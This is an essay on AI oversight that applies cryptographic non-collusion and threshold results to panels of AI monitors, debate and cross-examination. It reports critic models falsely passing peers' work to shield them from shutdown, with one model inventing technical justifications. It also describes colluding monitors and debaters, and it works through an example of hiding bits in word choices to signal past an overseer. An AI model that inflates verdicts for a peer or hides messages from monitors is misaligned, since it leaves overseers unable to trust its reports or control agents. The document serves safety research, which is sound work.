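# What non-collusion assumptions in cryptography teach about oversight by several AI systems

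## Oversight by several AI systems, and the assumption it rests on

In oversight by several AI systems, AI models check the work of other AI models on behalf of a person who could not check all of it alone. The person may lack the time, for example when a software agent takes thousands of small actions a day, or may lack the knowledge to judge the answer. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. An oversight scheme is any procedure in which AI systems help a person or a trusted program check the work of an AI system. In every such scheme, the checking model might help the model it checks. Cryptographers have studied protocols with conspiring participants since the 1980s, and they state which conspiracies each protocol survives. How much of that precision carries over to AI models is an open question.

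Suppose a company lets one model write changes to its payment software and a second model approve them. The writer submits a change that switches off the log of outgoing transfers, with a note that logging slows the system down. The reviewer can work out what the code does, but the overseer sees only the verdict. If only the writer has bad aims, the reviewer blocks the change, and if only the reviewer has them, it receives no bad change to approve. But if both models lean towards an outcome the overseer would reject, such as leaving less of their activity on record, the change can go through without any communication between them beyond the submission itself. The overseer is then more confident in the change than if nobody had checked it.

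Experiments have produced something close to this. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave a "critic" model tasks that, if done faithfully, would get another model shut down. In one task, the critic scored twenty of the other model's outputs against a benchmark, and the experimenters had designed those outputs to fail. All eight models in the study protected their peers in some way without being asked. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers as right. A replication on five of the models, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. It also found that critics shielded a human employee facing dismissal about as much as they shielded an AI, which is evidence against explaining the behaviour as loyalty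 among AIs. An overseer who receives the inflated score is misled whatever the critic's motive. The peer had neither asked for help nor promised anything in return, so a definition of collusion that requires an agreement would miss this case.

### Debate, cross-examination and monitoring

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules of debate, in which two models argue before a weaker judge. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge (or a model trained to imitate one) picks the winner. One debater's win is the other's loss, so a liar should face an opponent with a reason to expose the lie. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this from other methods called debate, in which models discuss a question in rounds and then vote, without a judge.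 Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. In the experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews, judges do worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Debate has had mixed results even when the debaters oppose each other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped human judges, but its effect on model judges varied. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

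If the debaters cooperate, the judge loses the only source of objections. Irving and colleagues saw this problem when they considered rewarding both debaters for honesty. Without a prior definition of honesty, the debaters could collude on statements that sound consistent but are both lies. Under the later rules of Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, the judge should assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, and should therefore take as true any claim that both accept. Two debaters can then get a falsehood accepted by agreeing on it. Barnes and colleagues answer that the judge's behaviour when both debaters lie does not matter much, because it does not change the best strategy. This is right when each debater is trying to win, but colluding debaters are not.

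Cross-examination is a way to find contradictions in what a model says. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one model makes a factual claim, and a second model questions the first over several turns and then judges whether the claim is correct. With the models of that time, the method caught over 70% of false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false. Barnes and colleagues use a stronger form in debate, where a debater may question several copies of its opponent that cannot communicate with each other, and may show the judge contradictions between their answers.

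Cooperation can undermine cross-examination if an examiner that favours the claim asks easy questions and passes it, or if copies find a way to communicate and coordinate their answers. Cross-examination can also fail without cooperation. In two of the three pairings that Cohen and colleagues tested, examiner and examinee were the same model under different prompts. A model with a settled false belief will give consistent answers about it, and an examiner that shares the belief has no grounds to reject them.

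A monitor is a model that approves or flags another model's actions, and monitors are already in daily use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a second agent reviews any action that would take a coding agent outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to review and 713 of those passed. Anthropic made a similar check the default in its coding tool in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a trial in which a research vendor slipped one dangerous command into the approval prompts of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89% of them.

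That trial provides little evidence about a monitor that sides with the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's own prose, so the agent cannot persuade it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor, the check still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that the company examined, the monitor identified the danger but read too much consent into the user's messages. Withholding the agent's prose does not help if the monitor already favors the agent, and at both companies the monitor and the agent come from the same developer. Trębacz and colleagues state that their system does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent, because such a model can word a harmful request harmlessly or do its damage inside the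 sandbox. They are describing a dishonest agent with an honest monitor; if both were dishonest, even a request that looks harmful could pass.

A panel of monitors makes it harder for an agent to get harmful actions approved through collusion. If every monitor must approve, the agent needs all of them to collude; under majority rule it needs more than half. An added monitor helps only to the extent that it would refuse to collude when the others do, and testing models one at a time may not reveal whether it would. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, lists collusion among the risks that arise in a population of systems, and warns that oversight designed for individual agents may not scale to cover them.

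### Computing with people one does not trust

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is the branch of cryptography that starts from the possibility that participants may conspire. In its founding puzzle, which Andrew Yao posed in 1982, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. If they had a mutual friend they both trusted, each could tell the friend a number, and the friend could announce who was richer. MPC replaces the friend with a protocol, a fixed sequence of messages between the parties that lets both learn the answer and nothing else beyond what the answer reveals.

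Cryptographers also use the trusted friend to define security. Parties under an attacker's influence are called corrupted, and parties that follow the protocol exactly are called honest. A protocol is secure if whatever an attacker can do in the real protocol, it could also do with the trusted friend. More exactly, for every attacker on the real protocol, there must be an attacker in the imaginary world with the trusted friend such that the attacker's output and the honest parties' outputs have essentially the same joint distribution in both worlds. In the imaginary world, an attacker can only choose what the corrupted parties submit and see what they receive back. By default, a single attacker directs all the corrupted parties and pools everything they know, so the standard definition assumes perfect collusion among them.

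The definition does not rule out harms that even the trusted friend could not prevent. For example, a millionaire can lie about their fortune, and two colleagues who compute their average salary can each work out the other's salary, however well the protocol hides the inputs.

Many MPC protocols rest on secret sharing, which Adi Shamir's scheme does with a little school algebra. Take the secret to be 7, a number between 0 and 10, and do all arithmetic modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. A dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and forms the line

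q(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

The secret is the line's height at x = 0. The dealer gives three people the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, one each. These are 10, 13 and 16, which become 10, 2 and 5 modulo 11.

Consider the first person, who holds the share 10. For any secret s between 0 and 10, exactly one line passes through s at x = 0 and 10 at x = 1, namely the line with slope 10 − s:

| Possible secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
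|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope that fits the share | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The dealer chose the slope at random, so seeing the share leaves every column as likely as it was before. One share therefore carries no information about the secret, however much computing power its holder has. The same holds for the other two shares because 11 is prime, which means division always works.

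Any two shares are enough to recover the secret. The first and second people subtract their shares to get the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, and then subtract the slope from the share at x = 1 to get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third get the slope 5 − 2 = 3 and the secret 2 − 2 × 3 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. For the first and third, the difference 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, is twice the slope, so the slope is 3 and the secret is again 7.

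The holders can also compute on numbers they cannot see. Suppose a second secret, 2, is shared using the line 2 + 5x, which gives shares 7, 1 and 6. If each holder adds their two shares, the results are 6, 3 and 0, which lie on the line 9 + 8x. Any two holders can then recover the sum, 9, without anyone learning either secret. Multiplication takes more work and requires the holders to exchange messages, but with both operations they can compute any function.

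A single holder acting alone, whether merely curious or malicious, learns nothing about the secret, but two holders who pool their shares learn all of it. Security therefore depends on whether the holders collude, and the designer can say in advance how much collusion the scheme tolerates. Other protocols tolerate more or less, depending on the security guarantees they provide.

### From secrets to correct answers

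MPC mostly protects secrets, whereas an overseer mostly wants a correct verdict and would often prefer fewer secrets. The example also shows how collusion can hide a wrong answer. Suppose all three people announce their shares so that an outsider can reconstruct the 7, and the third lies, saying 6 instead of 5. The three points no longer lie on a line, so the outsider knows that somebody lied, but not who. Now suppose the second and third collude. From their own shares they work out the whole line, including the first person's 10, and they announce 9 and 8. The points 10, 9 and 8 lie on the line 10x, so the outsider reconstructs the secret as 0 and finds no inconsistency. Agreement among several reports is therefore evidence that they are correct only if the parties making them could not have arranged it.

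Some protocols keep the result correct despite such lies, and the definition with the trusted party covers correctness as well as secrecy. But correctness there means that the parties computed an agreed function properly on whatever inputs they supplied. A party can still supply a false input, as the lying millionaire did. An overseer's difficulty is very often the input itself, a model's statement that the code is safe or the proof sound, and no theorem about MPC guarantees that such a statement is true. Each guarantee therefore needs its own argument before it is carried over from cryptography to AI oversight.

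A first step is to keep apart five assumptions that tend to share the name "non-collusion":

- A bounded number of corrupted parties: at most t of the n parties are corrupted, and those may conspire as they please.
- Non-collusion among dishonest parties: particular dishonest parties do not give one another particular kinds of help.
- Opposed interests: one party gains whatever the other loses, so neither profits from helping.
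- Isolation: the parties cannot exchange messages during the protocol, though they may have agreed on a strategy beforehand.
- Independence of failures: one party's failure does not make another's more likely.

A system can meet one of these assumptions without meeting the others. The company with the payment software could come close to isolation by running its writer and reviewer on separate machines and letting nothing pass between them except the proposed code. But if both models came out of the same training run, their failures could still coincide, and their interests would be opposed only if the reviewer gained something by catching the writer. It is also hard to tell afterwards which assumption failed. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) calls distinguishing coordination from correlation the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI systems, because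 shared training data or similar architectures can make models look coordinated when they are not. The bad change is deployed in either case, but the remedies differ, because cutting a channel between two models does not remove a blind spot they share.

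## How many dishonest parties a protocol can survive

In standard MPC, a single attacker controls all the corrupted parties. Lindell (2021) calls this attacker the adversary in *Secure Multiparty Computation*. The corrupted parties always coordinate and never betray each other, so the honest parties rely on a limit on how many parties the adversary controls.

Real conspirators rarely coordinate as well as they would under a single adversary's control, but cryptographers assume they do because it is the safer assumption. A single adversary could do anything to the honest parties that a badly coordinated group could, so a protocol that withstands the adversary also withstands the group. The drawback is that the designer can't count rivalry among the dishonest parties as protection. (Some definitions do divide the corrupted parties among several adversaries that don't help each other, but that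 is a further assumption.) For the proof of an ordinary three-server protocol with a threshold of one, "the servers do not collude" has to mean that no attacker controls more than one server.

Security therefore depends on the assumption that no more than t parties are dishonest. With two parties, t is 1. Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, state that the definition guarantees nothing if both are corrupt, because it is not meant to protect a party that deviates. The company with the payment software is in a worse position, because if its writer and its reviewer both favour the bad change, there is still an honest party to be harmed, the overseer, who cannot read the code.

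### Kinds of corruption

A passively corrupted party, also called semi-honest, follows the protocol while the adversary reads everything the party receives. An actively corrupted party, also called malicious, may deviate in any way, such as by sending false messages or stopping halfway. In the secret-sharing example, a holder who quietly shows a share to a friend is passively corrupted, and the holder who announced 6 instead of 5 is actively corrupted. Active corruption matters most for an overseer, since a false verdict is a deviation. An overseer can also be passively corrupted. For example, a monitor might give correct verdicts while the agent learns from the monitor what it checks for. Lindell adds an intermediate type, the covert adversary, which may cheat but which the protocol catches with a probability the designer sets. This model suits settings where the penalty for being caught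 outweighs the gain from cheating.

It also matters when the adversary chooses which parties to corrupt. A static adversary's choice is fixed before the protocol begins, while an adaptive adversary chooses during the run, based on what it has seen so far. Suppose a protocol draws a committee of five at random from a thousand parties, and the adversary can corrupt a hundred. A static adversary will hold a majority of the committee less than one time in a hundred, but an adaptive adversary can wait for the draw and then corrupt the committee. Lindell's description of adaptive corruption includes a party that starts out honest and later changes its behaviour, which fits a monitor that an agent persuades to take its side during a long exchange.

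A mobile adversary moves from party to party. When the owners of a machine discover the intrusion and clean the machine, that party becomes honest again, but by then the adversary has broken into another. It may visit every party within a year without ever controlling more than t at once. If the parties hold shares of a secret, the adversary can collect enough shares to recover it.

The defence is to refresh the shares. In the earlier example, three people held the shares 10, 2 and 5 of the secret 7, on the line 7 + 3x modulo 11. To refresh them, the holders add a random line that has height 0 at x = 0, say 4x, with heights 4, 8 and 1. The new shares are 3, 10 and 6, which lie on 7 + 7x, so the secret is still 7. An attacker who stole the first person's old share, 10, and later steals the second person's new share, also 10, would draw a flat line through them and conclude that the secret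 is 10. Because the added slope was random, one old share and one new share fit every possible secret equally well. This works only if the holders delete their old shares and the attacker has left the first person's machine before the refresh. Cryptographers count a party corrupted during a refresh as corrupted in both the period before it and the period after.

### The main bounds

Between 1986 and 1989, cryptographers worked out most of what a protocol can achieve for each number of corrupted parties. Their results rest on different assumptions. Some require private channels, which nobody else can read or alter. Some require a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message. Others require a hardness assumption, which is that some computational problem is too hard for any attacker with realistic resources. The results also differ in whether they provide fairness,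 meaning that the corrupted parties get their output only if the honest parties get theirs.

| Result | Corrupted parties | Out of ten | What holds | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988 | fewer than n/2, passive | 4 | perfect secrecy and a correct output | private channels, no hardness assumption |
| Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988 | fewer than n/3, active | 3 | the same, with fairness and a guaranteed output | private channels, no hardness assumption |
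| Rabin and Ben-Or, 1989 | fewer than n/2, active | 4 | the same, except for a small probability of error | private channels and broadcast, no hardness assumption |
| Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987 | up to n − 1, active | 9 | secrecy and correctness, but the adversary can abort the protocol | broadcast and a hardness assumption |
| Cleve, 1986 | n/2 or more, active | 5 or more | no protocol can be fair for every function | holds even with hardness assumptions |

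The n/2 in the first row comes from multiplication. Each holder in the earlier example can multiply their share of the secret 7 by their share of the secret 2. The products are 4, 2 and 8 modulo 11, and they lie on the curve 3 + 8x + 4x², whose value at x = 0 is 3, which equals 7 × 2 modulo 11. But multiplying two lines gives a parabola, and it takes three points to determine a parabola instead of the two needed for a line. In general, secrets that t parties cannot recover lie on curves of degree t, and their product lies on a curve of degree 2t, so the protocol needs at least 2t + 1 parties. The holders then exchange masked values to get the product back onto a line so they can use it in the next step.

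A protocol needs more holders if some of them may lie. With three holders, one false share left an outsider with three points that were not on one line and no way to tell who had lied. A fourth holder would have the share 7 + 3 × 4 = 19, or 8 modulo 11. If the third holder now lies, the outsider sees 10, 2, 6 and 8. Three of these points are on the true line, and no other line passes through more than two, so the outsider can recover the 7 and identify the liar. Correcting t lies in this way takes 3t + 1 holders, so fewer than n/3 of the holders can be dishonest. Rabin and Ben-Or need fewer holders because they give the other holders a secret check value for each share, so a liar has to guess a random number to pass off a false one. The small probability of error comes from the chance that the liar guesses correctly.

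Cleve's result concerns a very simple task, a fair coin toss between two people who do not trust each other. One of them must learn more about the outcome before the other does, and can quit if it looks bad. Adding rounds shrinks this advantage but never removes it.

### Why two parties cannot compute AND in secret

A better way of multiplying would not be enough to pass the n/2 limit without a hardness assumption. The smallest case, with two parties, shows why. Alice and Bob each hold a bit, and both want to learn the AND of their bits, which is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. If Alice holds 0, the answer is 0 whatever Bob holds, so she must learn nothing about his bit. The same applies to Bob when he holds 0. Both follow the rules, but either may study the messages afterwards with unlimited computing power. Suppose a protocol met these requirements.

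1. Let both hold 0, and let R be any record of messages that the protocol can then produce.
2. Each person's messages depend only on their own bit, their own random choices and the messages so far. The probability of R, when Alice holds a and Bob holds b, is therefore a product of two factors, A(a) × B(b).
3. Alice, holding 0, must not be able to tell whether Bob holds 0 or 1. So R must be equally likely in both cases, which means that B(0) = B(1). Bob's position is the same, so A(0) = A(1).
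4. Now let Alice hold 1. The probability of R is A(1) × B(0) if Bob holds 0 and A(1) × B(1) if he holds 1, and these are equal.
5. Alice has to answer 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Her own bit and random choices tell her nothing more about Bob's bit, so when she sees R she cannot always answer correctly.

The argument extends to any number of parties. If a ten-party protocol for AND kept the inputs secret from any five passively corrupted parties, Alice could play five of the parties and Bob the other five, and they would have the two-party protocol for AND that cannot exist.

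Step 3 no longer applies under a hardness assumption, because Alice's messages can determine Bob's bit as long as computing it would take her far too long. That is how Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson can allow n − 1 corrupted parties.

### Past the threshold

Protocols built for an honest majority lose secrecy all at once as corruption grows, as happened when two holders pooled their shares, and they can lose correctness just as abruptly. In the earlier example with four holders, the true shares were 10, 2, 5 and 8. Suppose the third and fourth holders are corrupt. Together they know the whole line, and they announce 8 and 7. The outsider now sees 10, 2, 8 and 7, and the first, third and fourth of these points lie on the line 10x. The procedure that corrected one lie now returns 0 as the secret and wrongly identifies the second holder as the liar.

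No general protocol can give full security while most parties are honest and also fall back on a weaker guarantee, secrecy and correctness with a possible abort, whenever they are not. Ishai, Katz and colleagues (2011) proved this in *On Achieving the "Best of Both Worlds" in Secure Multiparty Computation*, and noted that classical honest-majority protocols become completely insecure once the majority is gone. If a protocol with n parties must deliver an output despite t corrupted ones, it can keep the weaker guarantee only against fewer than n − t. Roughly, this is because a protocol that can finish without t silent parties lets the other n − t finish on their own, and a corrupted group of that size can exploit this. With five parties and t = 2, the weaker guarantee covers at most two corrupted parties, which full security already covers.

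The 1987 protocol avoids this sudden loss of security by letting any single party halt the computation. This looks like a good tradeoff for oversight. If every monitor on a panel must approve an action, any one of them can likewise block it, and a blocked action usually does less harm than a bad one, though each added monitor also adds false alarms.

The resemblance is weaker than it looks because the protocol makes corrupted parties prove only that they followed its instructions. Each party first commits to its input and its random choices, then attaches to every message a proof that the message is the one the protocol prescribes, without revealing the input. This works because the protocol prescribes every message. A model could prove in the same way that its weights produce its verdict from a given piece of code, but it could not prove that the verdict is right.

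### Assumptions that outsiders can refute

The table mixes two kinds of assumption that fail in different ways. A hardness assumption is a claim that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain problem, so anyone can refute it by finding one. The 1987 protocol needs functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret key. Lindell and Pinkas note that researchers widely believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

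The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in autumn 2026 is a clear example. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on n variables, for some fixed c greater than zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. In October OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, roughly as n · log log n / √(log n), with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the same conclusion independently, and Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation existed within a month.

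*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, lists results that had depended on the hypothesis, such as lower bounds on the time it takes to find large groups of mutually connected points in a network. Those bounds may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them. Nothing changed immediately in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could store.

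None of the protocols in the table depends on that hypothesis. A second result that autumn was more relevant to cryptography in daily use. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which underlie current US standards for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who saw the work in advance, concludes that at the sizes in use the attack needs vastly more computing resources than the best earlier ones. But the attack does show that security would grow much more slowly with size than cryptographers had believed. The group advises users to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics and to build systems in which a broken scheme is easy to replace. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recalls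 asking years earlier why the standards did not use less structured lattices and accept larger keys.

Such discoveries can't undermine the 1988 bounds, because their proofs set no limit on the adversary's computing power. However, according to Asharov and Lindell (2011), in *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation*, nobody had published a full proof in the 23 years before theirs. People who rely on the bounds can also reintroduce a hardness assumption without noticing, because the theorem assumes private channels, and building these over the internet normally requires encryption.

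The 1988 theorem depends on the premise that at most t of the parties are corrupted. This is a trust assumption, a claim about particular parties on a particular occasion, and no mathematical proof can test it. Outsiders can test a hardness assumption by attacking the underlying problem, such as a lattice problem, but they cannot work out by reasoning alone whether the operators of two servers have agreed to pool their data. Watching the protocol may not help either, since a passively corrupted party sends exactly the messages that an honest one would. The premise can also hold one day and fail the next. The people who know it has failed are often the ones who broke it, whereas news of a broken hardness assumption usually reaches everyone who relied on it.

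### What a threshold would demand of AI overseers

If the premise held for a panel of AI monitors, the overseer would not have to detect collusion or guess whether models can hide messages in ordinary text, because the guarantee would hold even if the corrupted monitors coordinated perfectly. It would also cover the unspoken coordination that Potter and colleagues observed.

But the remaining monitors must then be honest in the strict cryptographic sense. The theorems do not distinguish malice from error, so a well-meaning monitor that wrongly approves an action counts as corrupted for that action. One version of the monitor in Anthropic's coding tool missed 17% of the real cases of overstepping, and in each of those it would have counted as one of the t corrupted parties a protocol can tolerate. Exact compliance is also harder to define for a monitor than for a holder of shares, whose arithmetic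 can be checked by anyone who knows the inputs. A monitor instructed to block harmful actions has to use judgement, and two faithful monitors may disagree.

The overseer also needs a reason for its choice of t. Suppose five monitors vote and the majority decides, so that t is 2. If each missed 17% of bad actions and their misses were unrelated, three or more would miss the same action about 4% of the time. That would be some reason to choose 2, but it covers only honest mistakes and assumes unrelated misses, which there is little reason to expect from similar models. If some combinations of models are more likely to fail together than others, a list of those combinations would describe the risk better than any single number. As for deliberate deviation, all eight models that Potter and colleagues tested protected a peer in at least some conditions, so an overseer using a panel drawn from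 those eight would have no obvious basis for setting t below n on a task that could get another model shut down.

Models are easier to test than human parties. A developer can run the same model on thousands of cases and invite outsiders to look for one where it deviates, and a single such case refutes the claim that the model is honest in the strict sense. This makes the trust assumption somewhat more like those that outsiders can attack. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the model may meet inputs in use that nobody tried, and the next version needs to be tested again.

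Even the number of parties, n, may be hard to establish, because a panel of five copies of one model may amount to a single party. In that case n is 1, and the only threshold below it is t = 0, which means trusting the model outright.

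## Dishonest parties that do not help each other

An overseer who cannot name one honest model may still have reason to think that the dishonest ones will not help each other. Standard MPC cannot express that belief because it assumes a single adversary controls all the dishonest parties. Kamara, Mohassel and Raykova (2011) allowed for it in *Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation*. In their cloud computing setting, several customers with private data hand most of a joint computation to a server that has no data of its own and should not learn the result. A customer who colluded with the server's operator could expose the other customers' data, but the operator may have little to gain from it. To prove a protocol secure on the condition that no customer colludes with the operator, Kamara et al. had to define non-collusion.

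They define collusion as an exchange of "useful information", which is anything from which the colluding parties learn more about the honest parties' inputs than the protocol prescribes. This definition is about secrets, so it fits less well when a verdict is at stake.

### One adversary for each party

Kamara and colleagues give each corrupted party its own adversary, which sees only what that party sees and shares no memory with the other adversaries. This rules out any exchange outside the protocol, whether before it starts or after it ends. A designer who expects some parties to collude can still put those parties under the same adversary.

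They also change how the real protocol is compared with the imaginary world of the trusted friend. Suppose the protocol has Alice send Bob a random number, and both are corrupted. In the real run, they hold the same number. In the imaginary world, because the adversaries are separate, each has its own simulator, a program that has to invent what that adversary would have seen. The two simulators would invent different numbers, so comparing both views at once would reject a harmless protocol. Kamara and colleagues therefore check one adversary at a time. That adversary's view, together with the honest parties' outputs, must look the same in both worlds.

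However, the proof does not cover adversaries who pool their records. If two servers operate separately for a year and then merge their databases, the definition does not limit what they could learn from the merged data.

Separate adversaries and separate checks are enough for passively corrupted parties, because these parties follow the protocol and have no other way to communicate. But if Bob is actively corrupted and the protocol tells him to send Alice a random number between 0 and 10, he can send her his private bid instead. Alice then learns the bid through the protocol itself, even though the adversaries still share no memory.

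Kamara and colleagues deal with this by restricting what Bob is willing to do. Bob is non-cooperative towards Alice if someone who knew only Alice's final output, and whatever she knew beforehand, could forge a convincing record of the messages between them. In symbols, there must be an efficient simulator V such that, for all inputs,

V(y, z) ≈ the messages between Alice and Bob, given that Alice's output is y.

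Here z is Alice's prior knowledge, and ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart. If Bob sends a random number, the forger succeeds by picking one too. If Bob sends his bid, the forger fails unless Alice's output already reveals it.

They call Alice isolated if a forger, given only her output and prior knowledge, can reproduce everything she sees. They sketch a proof that this holds when every other adversary is non-cooperative towards her. An isolated party in this sense still receives messages but learns nothing useful from them, whereas isolation as one of the five assumptions listed earlier means that no messages pass.

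### When the assumption already contains the conclusion

The definition still has to specify how Alice behaves while Bob declines to help her. Kamara and colleagues warn that a careless choice makes the assumption so strong that it implies the security of the protocol. If the forgery has to succeed against a malicious Alice, the definition assumes that she can't trick Bob into helping her, which is what the protocol was supposed to ensure. If the forgery only has to succeed when Alice is honest, the assumption is too weak to be useful, because an honest party's view can always be simulated. Kamara and colleagues settle on an Alice who follows the rules. The assumption then means that Bob volunteers nothing, but a malicious Alice may still try to trick him, and the protocol has to stop her.

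The assumption that "the monitor will not cooperate with the model it monitors" can go wrong in the same way. It might mean that nothing the monitor does will help a bad action through. This rules out even the agent fooling the monitor, so it amounts to assuming that the oversight scheme works. Under that assumption, withholding the agent's prose from the monitor or adding another monitor could not improve oversight. The assumption might also mean only that the monitor will not help an agent that is behaving well, which is harmless but of no use to the overseer.

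A useful reading between these is that the monitor does no favours on its own initiative, but the agent remains free to deceive it, and the designer still has to show that the deception fails. This reading needs a definition of a favour, and the definition based on useful information does not work for verdicts. A monitor can approve a bad change while telling the agent only the verdict, which the agent was entitled to hear. The critics in Potter and colleagues' experiments could inflate a peer's scores without sending the peer any message, so under that definition they could count as perfectly non-cooperative.

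One could instead require that the monitor give the same verdict on the same action, whoever proposed it and whatever the verdict would mean for the proposer. This does not assume the conclusion, because a monitor that approves everything satisfies it. An overseer can also test it by submitting the same code several times, varying both the stated author and what will happen to the author if the code fails. The consequences have to vary because critics in the replication of the peer-preservation study shielded a human too, so a test that only swapped a model's name for a person's could have missed the favouritism.

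### What the assumption buys

The efficiency gain is clearest in a protocol that Kamara and colleagues adapt from work by Feige, Kilian and Naor. Alice and Bob want to compute a function of their private inputs, and a server does most of the computation.

1. Alice and Bob toss coins together, so that both hold the same random string.
2. Alice uses the string to scramble the whole computation and her own input. She sends both to the server.
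3. Bob uses the same string to scramble his input, and sends it to the server.
4. The server runs the scrambled computation on the scrambled inputs without understanding either, and returns a scrambled result.
5. Alice and Bob each use the string to read the result.

The parties perform the computationally demanding operations of public-key cryptography only for the coin toss, which they need just once. Bob's work depends on the length of his input and output, not on the size of the computation.

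If Alice colluded with the server, they would hold both Bob's scrambled input and the string that unscrambles it. A protocol that stayed secure against this collusion and still kept Bob's work small would amount to a two-party protocol in which one party does very little work. In 2011 the only known way to build one was with fully homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on encrypted data that was then too slow for practical use. Assuming that Alice and the server do not collude removes the need for it.

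Assuming that dishonest parties do not collude also makes security meaningful when nobody is honest. A single adversary that controls everyone already knows every secret, so there is nothing left to protect, but separate adversaries still have secrets from one another. Kamara and colleagues prove their protocol secure when the server deviates but is non-cooperative towards Alice and Bob, who are both passively corrupted. The proof does not cover an Alice who deviates, since she could scramble a different computation from the one they agreed on. Guarding against that takes a second, less efficient protocol in which the server checks some of her work.

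When all parties are corrupted, the guarantee covers only what each of them learns, because no honest party is left whose output has to be correct. This limits its appeal to an overseer who suspects every available model. If the overseer counts as an honest party, the guarantee also covers the correctness of the overseer's output, but still not the correctness of the inputs that the models supply.

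### Making collusion impossible

Some cryptographers have tried to stop parties from colluding even if they want to. Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, start from games such as poker, where two players who secretly share their hands have an unfair advantage. Ordinary MPC does not prevent this and can even make collusion easier. Players watched closely at a table may have no way to signal to each other, but if a protocol replaces the dealer, they exchange long messages full of random numbers and can secretly encode their cards in them.

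A party that can choose between several acceptable messages can use that choice to send hidden information. Suppose a reviewer writes a short approval note with ten places where either of two words would do, such as "change" or "edit". The note then has 2^10 = 1,024 possible versions. A reader who knows the code takes one word in each pair as 0 and the other as 1, and so receives 10 bits, enough to identify one line in a file of a thousand. If the hidden bits look random, the reviewer's notes have the same mixture of words as those of a reviewer who picks at random, and an overseer without the code cannot tell them apart.

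Lepinski and colleagues address the general form of this problem. Earlier work had proved that nobody can detect hidden messages where there is enough randomness to hide them in, and that secure protocols need a lot of randomness. Their protocol therefore tries to prevent hidden messages rather than detect them, and it has two phases. In the first, before anyone has seen a card, the players generate all the randomness they will need. They can hide messages in this phase, but they know nothing yet that they could not have told each other beforehand. In the second phase, the random choices are fixed, so at every step the other players will accept exactly one message for a given move in the game. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop.

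A small game shows why the first phase also requires sealed envelopes. Player 1 privately sees three cards, each red or black at random. Player 1 then publicly guesses the colour of the first card, player 2 the second and player 3 the third. If players 1 and 2 can communicate only by playing, and player 1 always guesses correctly, player 1's guess carries no information about the second card, so player 2 is right half the time. But if a protocol deals the cards using only public broadcasts, players 1 and 2 can agree on all their "random" choices beforehand. Player 2 can then decode every message meant for player 1, so both guess correctly every time. A sealed envelope prevents this by giving player 1 a secret that player 2 could not have known in advance.

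Even a collusion-free protocol leaves players some room to coordinate. Lepinski and colleagues compare the real protocol with an ideal in which each player sits in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and can communicate only with a trusted dealer. Even from inside the cage, players can follow a strategy they agreed on beforehand, signal through their moves, for instance by raising a bet, and compare notes afterwards. An AI critic in the same position could still inflate a peer's score without being asked. The real protocol also doesn't stop players from signalling by winking, coughing or timing their messages.

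### A mediator in the middle

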